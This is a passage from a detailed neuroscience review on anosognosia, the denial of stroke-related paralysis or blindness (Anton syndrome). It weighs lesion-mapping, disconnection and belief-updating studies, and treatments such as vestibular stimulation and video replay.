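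In the same year, Hans-Otto Karnath and colleagues got a different answer. They compared 14 recent stroke patients who denied their weakness with 13 who didn't. The groups were similar in age, lesion size and severity of weakness, and in how often patients had sensory loss, neglect or loss of part of the visual field. The clearest difference was in the back of the right insula, which was damaged significantly more often in the patients with denial. Karnath's team speculated that the insula integrates the signals people use to know how their limbs are working.

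Karnath and Baier, in *Anosognosia for hemiparesis and hemiplegia*, attribute the disagreement to Berti's comparison group. The 12 aware patients mostly had damage deep in the brain, whereas neglect more often comes from damage to the cortex. Comparing against them would therefore pick out cortical areas linked to neglect as well as areas linked to denial. The objection is fair, although it comes from the rival group. *What is Mine?* (Invernizzi, Gandola and colleagues, 2013) doesn't remove the difficulty. It describes five patients who denied that a paralysed limb was theirs but admitted the paralysis. Their lesions spared most of the regions that Berti's group had linked to denial, as the shared-network hypothesis predicts, but they too had neglect from mainly deep damage.

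The evidence for the insula is also limited. In groups of 14 and 13 patients, two or three unusual lesions can change the lesion map. Baier and Karnath examined 79 new patients in 2008 and again implicated the right insula, but they based this result on a comparison of only 11 patients in each group. All 11 patients in the affected group also felt that the limb was not their own, so the result could reflect that disturbance as much as the denial of paralysis.

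Time since the stroke may explain part of the disagreement. Vocat and Vuilleumier, whose work Karnath and Baier summarise, related lesions to denial three days and one week after the stroke. Both times, the most distinctive damage was in the insula and the deep structures near it. At one week, denial was also associated with damage to the premotor areas, the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, and structures around the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Premotor damage may therefore matter more for whether denial lasts than for whether it starts.

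Moro, Pernigo and colleagues (2016), in *Motor versus body awareness*, found a similar trend in a larger study of 70 patients. Of these, 25 only denied their paralysis, four only disowned the limb, 13 did both and 28 did neither. Denial was associated with damage to the insula, the cortex just above it and the upper part of the temporal lobe. Patients who still denied the paralysis after 40 days had wider damage, including to long fibre tracts. But Moro and colleagues call this comparison exploratory, because only six patients had recovered awareness by then and 14 hadn't.

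Another difficulty is that the 28 comparison patients were tested an average of 48 days after the stroke. Denial often fades within weeks, so some of them may also have denied their paralysis at first, which would hide differences between the groups.

### Why the arteries matter

When a clot blocks an artery, the tissue beyond the blockage dies together. In most of these patients the clot was in the middle cerebral artery, which supplies much of the side of the brain. The insula is in the middle of this territory, which also includes the premotor cortex, the areas linked to neglect and many of the fibres between them. If strokes nearly always destroy two neighbouring areas together, lesion mapping may point to the wrong one, and adding more patients doesn't help much if their strokes follow the same arteries.

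Lesions confined to the insula could help settle the matter, but they are extremely rare. Karnath and Baier cite a search of 4,800 stroke patients in the Lausanne registry that found only four, two of them on the right. One of those two was a 75-year-old woman who woke in the night feeling that a stranger's hand was touching her, and who did not recognise her own left arm. Her case suggests that the insula contributes to the sense of owning a limb, which is different from knowing whether it can move.

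The layout of the arteries also limits what Berti's result can show. If a separate monitor lay beside the premotor cortex, one blocked artery could destroy both, and the scans would look the same as if the monitor and the motor system shared tissue.

### Lost connections

Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019) carried out the largest of these studies of denied paralysis, *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*. They collected scans from 174 people who had had a first stroke in the right hemisphere. Of these, 95 denied their paralysis (a Bisiach score of 2 or 3) and 79 mentioned it without prompting (a score of 0). The researchers mapped the damaged tissue and then estimated which fibre tracts each lesion had cut.

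The researchers estimated which tracts each lesion had cut by placing it on maps of the fibres of healthy people. If a tract runs through the damaged area in most healthy brains, the lesion has probably cut it in the patient. The researchers then tested whether damage and estimated disconnection predicted denial after accounting for age, education, lesion size, time since the stroke, weakness, neglect and memory span.

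Denial was associated with damage to the insula, the tip of the temporal lobe and the striatum, a deep structure involved in selecting movements. It was also associated with disconnection in three systems:

- the premotor loop, which links the striatum to frontal areas that prepare movements
- part of the limbic system, which supports emotion and memory
- the ventral attention network, which helps people notice events that matter

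Pacella and colleagues suggest that damage to each of three brain networks contributes differently to anosognosia. Damage to the premotor loop would make it harder for patients to notice a failed movement. Cut limbic connections might give them trouble with general questions, such as why they are in hospital, and a cut attention network might keep them from treating signs of paralysis as important.

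A Bayes factor measures how much better one model accounts for the data than another. Adding any one of the four affected tracts to a model that included only the patients' characteristics and other symptoms gave a Bayes factor between 180 and 572. Adding any one damaged area instead gave a factor between 1.2 and 3.2, which is weak evidence at best. The best model combined the tracts with the damaged areas, and no single system explained denial on its own.

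These figures are less decisive than they look. The researchers inferred which tracts were cut from what each lesion would do to a typical brain, rather than measuring the patients' own fibres. They used the same lesion drawings to map the damaged areas, so any mistake in a drawing affects both analyses. The patients who denied their paralysis also had worse neglect, and statistical adjustment can only partly remove the effect of that difference. About 67 of the 174 patients had already appeared in an earlier study by the same group, apparently that of Moro and colleagues, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other.

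Monai, Bernocchi and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Network Disconnection in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, traced published images of lesions from 28 people who denied their paralysis onto a standard brain and compared them with the lesions of 35 stroke patients who had weakness but no denial. No region was damaged more often in the patients with denial, but their lesions disconnected more of the right temporo-parietal junction, the insula and the prefrontal cortex. The motor pathways were disconnected to a similar extent in both groups.

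The absence of a difference in local damage means little here, because published pictures often show only one or a few slices of the brain. The traced lesions averaged about 27 cubic centimetres, against 74 in the comparison group, and Monai and colleagues acknowledge that their tracings underestimate the damage. The two groups also differed in ways that could affect the result:

| | Denied paralysis (28) | Comparison group (35) |
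|---|---|---|
| Average age | 70 | 56 |
| Average time from stroke to scan | 91 days | 14 days |
| Patients with neglect | 22 | 12 |
| Lesions in the left hemisphere | 0 | 16, mirrored onto the right |

The most serious difference between the groups is in neglect. The researchers could not adjust for it because the published cases gave incomplete information, so some of the extra disconnection may reflect neglect rather than denial. Some comparison patients also had brainstem strokes, and none of the patients with denial did. The shared-network hypothesis predicts that damage this low on the motor pathway would not cause denial, although Karnath and Baier note that others have reported denial after brainstem damage.

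### Denied paralysis and denied blindness

If one central system monitors all functions, the damage in people who deny blindness should have something in common with the damage in people who deny paralysis. *Network Localization of Awareness in Visual and Motor Anosognosia* (Kletenik, Gaudet and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 267 lesions that had caused vision loss or weakness, in people who were or were not aware of the deficit. The study used resting scans of 1,000 healthy people to find which brain regions' activity normally rises and falls together with activity at each lesion's location. Two regions can have this kind of functional connection without a direct fibre between them.

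Lesions that made patients deny blindness were connected to the visual association cortex, which processes signals from V1, and to the posterior cingulate, on the inner surface of the brain. Lesions that made patients deny paralysis were connected to the insula, the supplementary motor area (which helps to prepare movements) and the anterior cingulate. Both kinds of lesion were connected to the hippocampus and the precuneus, which have a role in memory. In a press release reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Unmasking Anosognosia*, Kletenik suggested that people need memory to notice a deficit, because they have to compare what they see now with what they used to see. The Cognitive Awareness Model gives stored knowledge a similar role.

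Pini, Bisio and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence of Visual and Motor Awareness in Human Parietal Cortex*, also found separate and shared components. Denied blindness involved damage to V1 and the visual areas around it, while denied paralysis involved motor regions. Both involved disconnection affecting frontal and parietal regions that control attention and combine information from several senses.

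Both studies found something common to the two kinds of denial, but in different places. Weaknesses in both make it hard to choose between them. Kletenik's lesions include cases from Pacella's study, so the motor results are not independent of that work. Pini's study had only 16 people who denied being blind, according to *Visual and Motor Anosognosia*, Monai, Palacino and colleagues' conference abstract on the same research. The 16 comparison patients were blind in only half of the visual field, and the researchers copied each lesion onto the other hemisphere to imitate complete blindness. Nobody knows whether someone with such damage in both hemispheres would have admitted being blind.

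### Does the right hemisphere monitor both sides?

Babinski wondered whether only right-hemisphere lesions cause anosognosia. Left-hemisphere lesions can cause it too, but they seem to do so less often. *Error awareness and the insula* cites a review of 27 studies in which the median rate was 26% after right-hemisphere strokes and 10% after left-hemisphere strokes. This difference would make sense if the right hemisphere contained a monitor for the whole body.

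Part of the difference comes from who can be tested. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* (Simioni, Basilico and Gandola, 2025) reviewed 25 studies with 640 patients. Researchers had tested only 495 of them, mostly because of language problems. Between 12% and 15% of those tested were unaware of their weakness, depending on the method and cut-off. Rates in the group studies ranged from 3.6% to 50%. In one study, an interview identified 10% of patients as unaware, while the VATA-m picture test identified 40%.

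Anaesthetising one hemisphere at a time gives equally variable results. Across studies, between 66% and 100% of patients were unaware of their temporary weakness when the right hemisphere was anaesthetised, and between 0% and 86% were unaware when the left was. In a study by Gilmore and colleagues, all eight patients could later recall the weakness after anaesthesia of the left hemisphere, and none could after anaesthesia of the right. Dywan and colleagues found that 66% of patients were unaware of the weakness, whichever hemisphere was anaesthetised.

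Some researchers argue that people with anosognosia after left-hemisphere damage have the usual roles of the two hemispheres reversed. Baier and colleagues described a right-handed woman who denied her right-sided weakness after a large left-hemisphere stroke. She had severe neglect of the right side but no language problems, and brain imaging showed that she used her right hemisphere for language. Such a reversal can explain individual patients, but probably not all of them. Simioni and colleagues found that 110 of the 150 patients whose handedness was known were right-handed, and most right-handed people have language on the left. In another study, 95% of patients with anosognosia were right-handed, as were 95% of those without it. The lesions in left-hemisphere patients also resemble those in right-hemisphere patients, although no large study has compared left-hemisphere patients with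 and without denial.

Jargon aphasia is also a problem for the idea that the right hemisphere does all the monitoring. It usually follows left-hemisphere damage, and patients are unaware that their language, a left-hemisphere function, has failed. These patients are rarely counted in the statistics on denied paralysis because they can't answer the interview questions.

Gainotti explains the asymmetry without any special monitor. He proposes that language has made the left hemisphere's processing more conscious and deliberate, while the right hemisphere works more automatically. People would then tend to be unaware of problems caused by right-hemisphere damage, especially problems with automatic functions such as orienting attention. He therefore predicts that patients will be less aware of neglect than of paralysis. Five studies that assessed both in the same patients found this. Bisiach's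 group, for example, found that 33% were unaware of their paralysis and 88% of their visual deficits, which included neglect. Marcel and colleagues found that 29% were unaware of their weakness and 50% of their neglect.

A simpler explanation for these figures is that neglect may be harder to discover than paralysis, whichever hemisphere is damaged. A paralysed arm fails every time its owner tries to use it, whereas people with neglect don't notice what they are missing. Since both deficits came from right-hemisphere damage, comparing them can't show that the left hemisphere is more conscious. Gainotti also accepts that some patients might deny their paralysis because they neglect the left side of space, including the arm.

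### Which hypothesis the results support

Berti's premotor findings support the shared-network hypothesis, though the reservation about neighbouring tissue still applies. Hulbig objects that patients can plan movements while unaware of their paralysis, so self-monitoring must operate independently of the systems for action. But this shows only that planning can continue when monitoring fails, which could also happen if the two depend on different parts of one network. Jargon aphasia also fits the hypothesis well, if the patients have lost the standard for correct speech.

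Karnath's results don't fit any of the three hypotheses neatly. The insula receives signals from many parts of the body and could be a central monitor, but in Kletenik's study it belonged to the network for denial of paralysis, not to the common network. If the insula is a monitor, it probably checks the body rather than every function.

Pacella's study is the best evidence for the disconnection hypothesis, and Monai's adds a little more, but neither shows that the monitor itself survives. Pacella's best model included damaged areas as well as cut tracts, and one of the three disconnected systems was the premotor loop, so her results also partly support a shared network.

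The two 2023 comparisons of blindness and paralysis favour a model in which each function has its own check and a common system uses the results. This is close to DICE, which can also explain Jehkonen's patients, who were aware of one deficit but not another, if the stroke cut only some of the links. The left-hemisphere cases make it unlikely that any such common system is confined to the right hemisphere. To show that a monitor is intact but cut off, researchers would need to find patients who deny their paralysis but detect it normally when the same information reaches them by another route.

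## How a missed signal becomes a lasting belief, and what corrects it

A missed signal can explain why a patient believes for a moment that a paralysed arm has moved. It is harder to explain why the patient still believes the arm works a week later, after seeing it lie still, hearing about the stroke from doctors and relatives, and failing at washing, dressing and walking. According to *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now* (Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues, 2021), people who deny their paralysis also fall more often than other stroke patients. When somebody points out these problems, they tend to blame something else, such as a sprain, a fracture or even a recent cold.

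Patients who concede that they are paralyzed may not stay convinced. Langer and Bogousslavsky describe a woman who insisted that the fingers of her left hand would move if she tried, and who advised the doctor to step aside in case her left leg kicked him. After repeated confrontations she told him, "Since you say you think I'm paralyzed I believe I am". When asked very soon afterwards whether she believed this, she said no.

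### Two impairments instead of one

In 2005, Martin Davies, Anne Davies and Max Coltheart applied a two-factor theory of delusions to this problem. One impairment explains where a false belief comes from, and a second explains why the person doesn't give it up. When a patient denies that an arm is paralysed, the first could be any fault that keeps the arm's failure to move from registering, such as lost sensation, neglect or a faulty comparator. The second is a reduced ability to reject an idea that is implausible or conflicts with the evidence.

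The first impairment plays a smaller role here than in most delusions. People with Capgras syndrome believe that impostors have replaced those close to them, and something must have suggested such a new and strange idea. A patient who denies paralysis still holds a belief that was true until the stroke, so the first impairment only has to keep the patient from discovering that it is no longer true.

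| | Revises beliefs normally | Has trouble revising beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Notices the arm's failures** | Knows about the paralysis | Probably knows about the paralysis, but may cling to other mistaken ideas |
| **Does not notice them** | Misses the paralysis at first, then works it out or accepts what others say | Goes on denying the paralysis |

The lower left cell may explain why most people with poor sensation in a paralysed arm know that it is paralysed. They may not feel the paralysis, but they can infer it. According to discovery theory, people also learn of sensory losses in general by inference.

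The theory has more trouble explaining why denial is selective. Someone with a general difficulty in revising beliefs should keep many outdated beliefs about themselves, yet patients who deny paralysis may talk freely about their back pain, tiredness or hernia. A defender of the theory can reply that people feel pain and tiredness directly, without having to infer them. This reply works less well for the two patients in Jehkonen's study who knew about their neglect but not their weakness. People don't feel neglect, so these two must have learned about it from evidence or from other people, but they had not learned about their weakness in the same way.

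Ramachandran suggested a possible source of the second impairment. In his view, the left hemisphere keeps a person's beliefs consistent by playing down facts that don't fit, and the right hemisphere forces a change in those beliefs when the mismatch becomes too great. After a right-hemisphere stroke, nothing would force that change.

### Do patients revise their beliefs?

Vocat, Saj and Vuilleumier (2013), in *The riddle of anosognosia*, looked for the second impairment with a task that did not involve the arms. Patients guessed a word from a series of clues, the last of which gave the answer away. Those with anosognosia were overconfident and kept wrong guesses when a new clue contradicted them. General problems with reasoning or memory did not explain this, and all the patients found the right word after the final clue.

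This is a mild impairment. The patients could abandon a wrong answer once the evidence was overwhelming, and a motionless arm seems at least as plain as the final clue to a riddle. Vocat and colleagues suggest that trouble with revising beliefs leads to denial only in combination with losses of movement, sensation or attention. Patients would then hear the clues to a riddle clearly but receive only weak evidence about the arm. That doesn't explain why they also reject what the doctor tells them, which they hear just as clearly. Perhaps a guess in a riddle is easier to give up than a belief based on decades of having two working arms.

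Kirsch and colleagues tested how patients revise beliefs about their own hands. They recruited 26 people with left-sided paralysis after a right-hemisphere stroke, 11 of whom denied being paralysed. An experimenter placed something that needs two hands (a pair of gloves, a shirt to button, or a knife and fork) 30 centimetres to the left or right of the patient's midline. The patient rated from 0 to 10 how well they could use it, tried for up to a minute, and rated how well they had done. Then they rated again how well they could use it. Each patient did this once on each side, with a different object.

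None of the 26 could do any of the tasks. Beforehand, the patients with anosognosia rated themselves much higher than the others did. After trying, most of them recognised that they had failed, whichever side the object was on. The side mattered only when they predicted their performance again. If the object had been on the left, their ratings went back up (P = 0.003), and only three of the 11 kept the rating they had given just after failing. If it had been on the right, only three patients raised their ratings, and the average rise was not significant.

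One patient admitted failing to put on the gloves but still claimed to be able to do it. "I just could not do it now," the patient said, and then, "If we were at home, this would be no problem." The patient accepted the failure but treated it as evidence only about that one attempt. They had registered the mismatch at the moment of failing, so neither a broken comparator nor a hidden deficit explains the continued claim.

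To describe the revision mathematically, Kirsch and colleagues used a version of the weighted average that also describes felt movement:

second prediction = first prediction + w × (rating after trying − first prediction)

Here w is the weight the patient gives to the failure. In one version, w was the patient's confidence rating after trying, divided by the sum of the confidence ratings before and after. In the other, w was 1 / (1 + neglect score), so worse neglect meant less learning. Suppose a patient first predicts 8 and then rates the attempt 0. In the first version, if the patient was equally confident before and after, w is one-half and the second prediction should be 4. In the other version, if the neglect score is 3, w is one-quarter and the second prediction should be 6.

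For objects on the left, the patients' actual second predictions were closer to those of the neglect version than to those of the confidence version (P = 0.008). They differed significantly from the confidence version's predictions (P = 0.042) but not from the neglect version's. For objects on the right, neither version clearly failed. Kirsch and colleagues conclude that patients with neglect can see an error on the left without treating it as important enough to change what they believe about themselves.

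The model is only weak evidence for this. Each patient had a single neglect score, which gave the same weight on both sides, so the formula can't explain why patients learned from failures on the right and not on the left. The researchers also scaled the scores from 0 to 100. If they used the scores in that form, a score of only 9 would reduce the weight to one-tenth, and the model would predict that almost anyone with neglect would go back to their first answer. The difference between the two sides is stronger evidence, but it comes from 11 patients who each made one attempt per side.

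Kirsch and colleagues also object to the two-factor theory itself, because it treats the impairments as separate faults that happen to occur together. They think that sensing a movement, judging one's own performance and seeing oneself as others do normally support each other, and that the stroke disconnects them. Their results fit this view, but also fit a two-factor theory in which the second impairment is a failure to generalise.

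### Denial as self-protection

In the 1950s Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn argued that patients deny a disability because they can't bear it, and that people who are perfectionists or can't tolerate weakness are especially likely to. Their idea dominated the field for more than three decades. They based it on interviews with patients' relatives and close associates. According to *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Formica, De Salvo and colleagues, 2022), they found that patients with anosognosia had used denial to cope before their illness more often than patients who knew about their deficits. This is evidence that personality matters, but the relatives gave it after watching the patient deny a paralysed arm, which could easily have influenced their memories.

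Personality also can't explain why denial is more common after right-hemisphere strokes, as Weinstein himself later acknowledged in a paper with Friedland. For most people, losing the use of the right hand should be at least as upsetting as losing the use of the left. Denial doesn't reliably protect patients from distress either. Langer and Bogousslavsky cite work that found depression equally often in patients with and without anosognosia.

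More recent defenders of the idea make a weaker claim. They suggest that brain damage impairs the realistic thinking that normally keeps wishes in check, so patients can believe what they would like to be true. They point out that denial fluctuates, and that some patients briefly become aware of their paralysis and deeply upset when they talk about losses in psychotherapy, even losses unrelated to the stroke.

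If a wish to avoid distress maintains denial, upsetting patients should affect it. *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* describes an experiment with eight patients who denied their paralysis and eight who didn't. The patients did a sentence-completion test unrelated to movement. In the easy part they supplied the obvious last word, and the experimenter praised them ("Excellent work"). In the hard part they had to supply a word that made no sense, and the experimenter criticised them. Before and after each part, patients answered seven questions about what they could do, and then had to attempt some of those actions. Scores ran from 0 (fully aware) to 7.

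After the criticism, the patients with anosognosia improved by 2.55 points, compared with 0.75 in the comparison group. Praise did not improve awareness. One woman who had insisted she could clap her hands said after the criticism, "I don't think I can move this arm now, it feels weak." The criticism always came second, so the researchers tested two more patients with anosognosia in the reverse order, and they too improved only after criticism. One to three days later, the patients' scores on Feinberg's scale were no different from before the experiment.

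The result doesn't settle whether denial is motivated. If denying paralysis were a defence, people might be expected to deny it more firmly when upset, and the opposite happened. But a supporter of the defence theory could say that the criticism had lifted the denial, and the researchers note that the theory could predict either outcome. They prefer the explanation that damage to the insula and nearby structures weakens the signals that make news about one's body feel important, and that a social rebuke supplies the missing feeling by a different route.

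A less interesting explanation is that anyone who has just been told several times that they are doing badly will claim less about their abilities. The patients who already knew they were paralysed are a poor check on this because they had little room to lower their claims, and the study had no condition without feedback. One patient with anosognosia did additional tests and judged her own drawings no more harshly after the criticism. If patients had become more cautious in general, her judgement of the drawings should have changed too, but she was only one person.

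### Knowing without saying so

Defenders of motivated denial often cite implicit awareness, because a person can hide from a fact only if they know it at some level. The evidence for implicit awareness is mixed. Ramachandran offered patients a simple one-handed task or a two-handed task with a larger reward. Patients who denied their paralysis tended to choose the two-handed task and kept choosing it after they failed, so their choices gave no sign of hidden knowledge. Cocchini and colleagues compared patients' answers on the VATA-m picture test with how they approached two-handed tasks, and found that the two could disagree. However, the tests might differ in difficulty, which alone could produce such a disagreement.

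Moro, Pernigo and colleagues (2011), in *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness*, avoided this problem by taking both measures from the same task. They showed 12 patients with anosognosia five large objects, including a basin, an umbrella and a tray with six glasses on it, and asked how many hands they would need to pick each one up and hold it level. All 12 said two. The patients then picked the objects up, four times each. People who expect the other hand to help grip one end, while those who have to manage with one hand grip near the middle.

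| Patients | Average position of the working hand (0% = right end, 50% = centre) |
|---|---|
| Five who had neglect but knew they were paralysed | 43–50% |
| One with anosognosia, the only one with left-hemisphere damage | 40% |
| Four with anosognosia | 25–29% |
| Five with anosognosia | 9–20% |
| Two with anosognosia | 0% |

Moro and colleagues counted an average hand position of at least 25% as implicit awareness, which five patients reached. But four of them only just reached it, and their grip was closer to that of the patients below the cut-off than to that of the patients who knew they were paralysed. A person with one working arm would not hold a tray of six glasses at 27%. These patients may have had a partial or wavering expectation that the other arm would help, which would be less than secret knowledge of the paralysis. They could also have learned over the four attempts that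 a rod tips when held by the end. The result for the two patients at 0% is clearer, because they picked up every object as if the other hand were about to take the far side.

Another patient showed the opposite pattern. He hardly denied the paralysis in the interview, scoring 1 out of 23, but said he would need two hands for every object and grasped most of them at the right-hand end.

The same study measured emergent awareness, in which a patient recognises the deficit only when asked to perform an action. Patients judged how well they could do five two-handed actions, such as tying a knot and dealing cards, before, during and after trying. Each action scored 3 if the request alone made the patient realise there was a problem, 2 if they realised while trying, 1 if they realised only after failing, and 0 if they never did. Three patients scored 8, 9 and 14 out of 15, which Moro and colleagues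 counted as emergent awareness. But they set the cut-off at the top quarter of the same 12 patients, so about three were bound to pass. All 12 admitted to difficulty with at least one action, much as most of Kirsch's patients could tell that they had just failed.

None of the three patients with emergent awareness had implicit awareness, and the scores on the two tasks were negatively correlated (r = −0.68). The two patients who took hold of every object at the very end were among the three who most readily admitted failure in words. If both behaviours drew on the same hidden knowledge, the same patients should have shown both. The groups are small, but the result suggests that the knowledge that guides a hand and the knowledge a patient can put into words depend on different processes, and that a stroke can spare either one.

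### What restores awareness

The oldest treatment is to run cold water into the ear on the neglected side, which stimulates the organ of balance and temporarily shifts the patient's attention towards that side. *Restoring awareness* (Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou, 2014) describes reports since 1987 of patients who temporarily stopped denying their paralysis after this vestibular stimulation. Because these patients could briefly admit the paralysis, the stroke can't have destroyed their ability to recognise it, though it may have cut that ability off from the evidence.

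Other kinds of stimulation have worked less well. Beschin and colleagues tried moving visual patterns, prism glasses and mild electrical stimulation through the skin in five patients with severe anosognosia and neglect. A combination of these briefly improved one patient's awareness, and neglect improved temporarily in two others. Since awareness and neglect improved in different people, relieving neglect does not seem to be enough to end denial.

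The longest-lasting improvement followed a 90-second video. Fotopoulou and colleagues (2009) filmed L.M., a 76-year-old woman whose left arm was completely paralysed, as she answered questions about her paralysis. She said she could walk and clap, and she remembered washing and dressing herself without help. Immediately after they played the film back to her, she said that she hadn't been very realistic and that the video had changed her mind. A month later she was still aware of the paralysis, and her depression score was above average. Besharati and colleagues call this the first reported case of lasting recovery of awareness through treatment.

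The immediate change is hard to attribute to chance. Its persistence is weaker evidence that the film worked, because most patients stop denying their paralysis within weeks anyway, and L.M. might have become aware in that month without it. The same group later reported that video replay improved awareness again, but the evidence is still limited to individual cases with no comparison group.

It isn't obvious why a film should succeed where the patient's own eyes have failed. Doctors often bring the paralysed arm over to the patient's right side, where neglect shouldn't hide it, and the patient usually goes on denying the paralysis. The film differs in two ways:

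- It shows the patient from outside, as other people see her.
- It shows the attempt later, when she is no longer trying to move.

The second difference matters if a motor command creates the false feeling of movement. Somebody watching a film issues no command, and neither did the patients who could see that the rubber hand was still when they weren't trying to move it. On this explanation, L.M.'s sight and her judgement of what she saw were both intact, and the film gave her the same evidence without interference from the prediction.

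Researchers have also tried to give patients an outside view of themselves through questions instead of film. Marcel and colleagues found that patients were more likely to admit their deficits when asked about them in the third person than in the first. Fotopoulou used a similar method with a man whose severe head injury had left him unaware of his memory problems. She asked what he thought about somebody else with a brain injury who was upset by memory difficulties, and he gradually became more aware of his own. One patient, E.D., accepted her stroke on her doctors' authority ("The doctors tell me I have had a stroke, they must be right") and later came to accept it herself. The woman who believed she was paralysed because her doctor said so had heard similar evidence, but her belief did not last.

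Some patients misjudge other people's paralysis as well as their own. Moro and colleagues asked patients whether they could get dressed, cut meat, drive a car and do other everyday things, then asked the same about another paralysed patient sitting in front of them in a wheelchair. Of the 11 who answered, four overestimated only their own abilities and seven also overestimated the other patient's. Kirsch and colleagues cite evidence that people with anosognosia have trouble taking another person's point of view, especially after damage to the lower part of the parietal lobe. Seeing a film of their own arm may do little to correct the seven patients' beliefs, because they misjudged paralysis even in somebody else.

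## Missing input that is not registered as missing: denied blindness

People with Anton syndrome are blind but maintain that they can see, even though they may walk into furniture and misdescribe the people in front of them. Strokes usually cause the blindness by damaging the visual cortex on both sides of the brain. This type of blindness is called cortical blindness, and the pupils still react to light. People who deny that an arm is paralysed can still look at it, but people with Anton syndrome have lost the sense they would need for an equivalent check.

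### Two men who said they could see

*Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* (Zukić, Sinanović and colleagues, 2014) describes a 76-year-old man who came to hospital with sudden weakness on his left side. A CT scan showed a stroke towards the back of the right hemisphere, and he had lost the left half of his visual field. Soon afterwards he had a second stroke, this time in the left occipital lobe, which contains V1 and the visual areas around it, and he gradually lost the rest of his sight.

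The staff first noticed a problem when he asked for a wide-open door to be opened. Asked where the door was, he pointed in the wrong direction. He gave a completely wrong description of his doctor and couldn't reach the doctor's outstretched hand. Tests of his visual evoked potentials, the brain's electrical responses to what the eyes see, found no response from either eye. He went on insisting that he could see and had not fully stopped when he left hospital. His sight never came back.

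*Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes the second patient, a 61-year-old man with three earlier brain haemorrhages. A scan showed a new haemorrhage about 6.5 cm across in the right parietal and occipital lobes, and old damage in much the same part of the left hemisphere. He could identify objects by touch but not by sight, and he didn't blink when something moved suddenly towards his eyes. Five days after he arrived, and after surgeons had removed part of the clot, he could give his name, the hospital and the month, and he said that he could see. When the staff showed him a pair of scissors, he reported a white coat. He also misidentified a watch and, when they corrected him, insisted that he had been right. About a month after the haemorrhage he could recognise objects close to his face, and by then he acknowledged that his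 sight was poor.

Such patients are rare. StatPearls, an online medical reference, counts 28 published cases between 1965 and 2016, while a 2024 review cited by Ferreira and colleagues collected 72. Doctors tend to publish the most striking cases. They examine patients at different times and with different tests, and seldom compare them with cortically blind people who know that they are blind. *Anton syndrome after subarachnoid hemorrhage and delayed cerebral ischemia* notes that most cortically blind people do know, so damage to both occipital lobes is not enough to cause denial, and a theory has to identify what else is needed. With so few patients, most of them elderly and with several strokes, nearly every theory fits at least one of them. A single case is more useful for ruling out a supposedly necessary cause than for showing what usually causes denial.

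### No signal and a signal of nothing

When healthy people switch off the light, they see darkness, because their eyes and visual cortex still work and the brain receives the information that there is no light. Someone who has lost V1 on one side doesn't see a black patch in the blind half of the visual field, any more than other people see blackness behind their heads. The difference is like that between a fuel gauge that reads zero and a dashboard with no fuel gauge. In *When visual metacognition fails*, Michel, Gao and colleagues (2024) illustrate visual losses with partly grey pictures, but they warn that the grey stands for missing input, not a perception of grey.

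Everyone has a small gap of this kind, the natural blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the eye and there are no light receptors. Even when the other eye is closed and can't supply the missing input, people don't see a hole, because the brain fills the gap to match its surroundings. They discover it only through a test, such as moving a dot until it vanishes. Because the blind spot is present from birth, it can't show whether people notice a loss of vision.

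Strokes that cause hemianopia, the loss of half the visual field, are a better comparison. Michel and colleagues collected studies in which between 19% and 88% of patients were unaware of the missing half. The timing of the test probably explains some of this spread, since the study that found 19% tested patients within a week of the stroke, while one that found 62% tested them within 24 hours. The wording of the question matters too. *Adaptation to poststroke visual field loss* reports that in a study of 479 patients with field loss, 16% did not complain of it, but a patient may know about a loss without complaining.

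Patients with hemianopia rarely claim to see things that aren't there. Most accept the loss when a doctor maps their visual field and shows them the result, though a few remain unaware for months. Some turn their head and eyes to bring the missing side into view. This can hide the loss, because they miss fewer things, or reveal it if they notice the new habit.

### Levine's discovery theory

The neurologist David Levine argued in 1990 that people don't feel the loss of a sense directly but have to discover it, much as someone with a blind spot does. They need to notice their failures, such as collisions or missed words, attribute them to their own sight, and remember enough of them to conclude that the problem is lasting. A clear-headed person can do this fairly quickly, but confusion, poor memory or poor attention could prevent it.

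The theory explains why patients with hemianopia often change their minds when they see the test result. It also explains why people seem to notice total blindness more often than hemianopia. Total blindness should be easier to discover because it disrupts almost everything a person does, while hemianopia leaves half the visual field usable. The comparison of rates is rough, because they come from different groups of patients at different times.

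Several patients seem to have noticed a problem and drawn the wrong conclusion. One man who lost his colour vision told his doctors that everything they showed him was greyish, and blamed poor lighting when they confronted him with the loss. *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman who denied being blind but, near the end of her stay, asked a nurse to light some candles because the room was dark.

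People who deny total blindness but don't seem confused are harder for Levine's theory to explain. *An Atypical Presentation of Anton Syndrome in a Patient with Preserved Cognition* describes one such patient. Zukić's patient was fully alert when he arrived and didn't deny his weak arm and leg, although that was before his second stroke. But Maddula's patient had mild dementia, and Ferreira and colleagues could not rule out delirium in theirs. Even a patient who knows what month it is can reason poorly about unfamiliar evidence. Michel and colleagues cite a study in which patients unaware of their hemianopia were overconfident when solving riddles, as were Vocat's patients who denied their paralysis. A subtle impairment of this kind could rescue Levine's theory, but it would also make the theory harder to refute unless researchers measured reasoning separately.

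Memory loss alone is a weaker explanation for denied blindness. Patients with Anton syndrome usually become aware of their blindness over days or weeks and don't clearly go back to denying it, whereas someone with lasting amnesia should keep forgetting that they are blind. Memory loss could still contribute early on, and Kletenik's network study linked lesions that cause denied blindness to the hippocampus.

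### A faulty monitor or false sight

Kenneth Heilman proposed that part of the visual association cortex acts as a visual monitor, which evaluates incoming visual information and passes the result to other areas, including those for speech. If a stroke destroys the monitor or cuts it off, the speech areas receive no signal that sight has failed, and the patient makes up an answer.

Yew, Abdul Halim and colleagues (2014), in *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome*, describe a 57-year-old man who went blind after strokes in both occipital lobes, recovered enough sight to read, and went blind again after another stroke there five years later.

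| | First episode | Second episode |
|---|---|---|
| **Sight measured in hospital** | Could tell light from dark | Could detect a moving hand |
| **Denied the loss** | No | Yes |
| **What happened next** | Could read and watch television after six months | Stopped denying the loss within about a week, with no measured improvement in sight |

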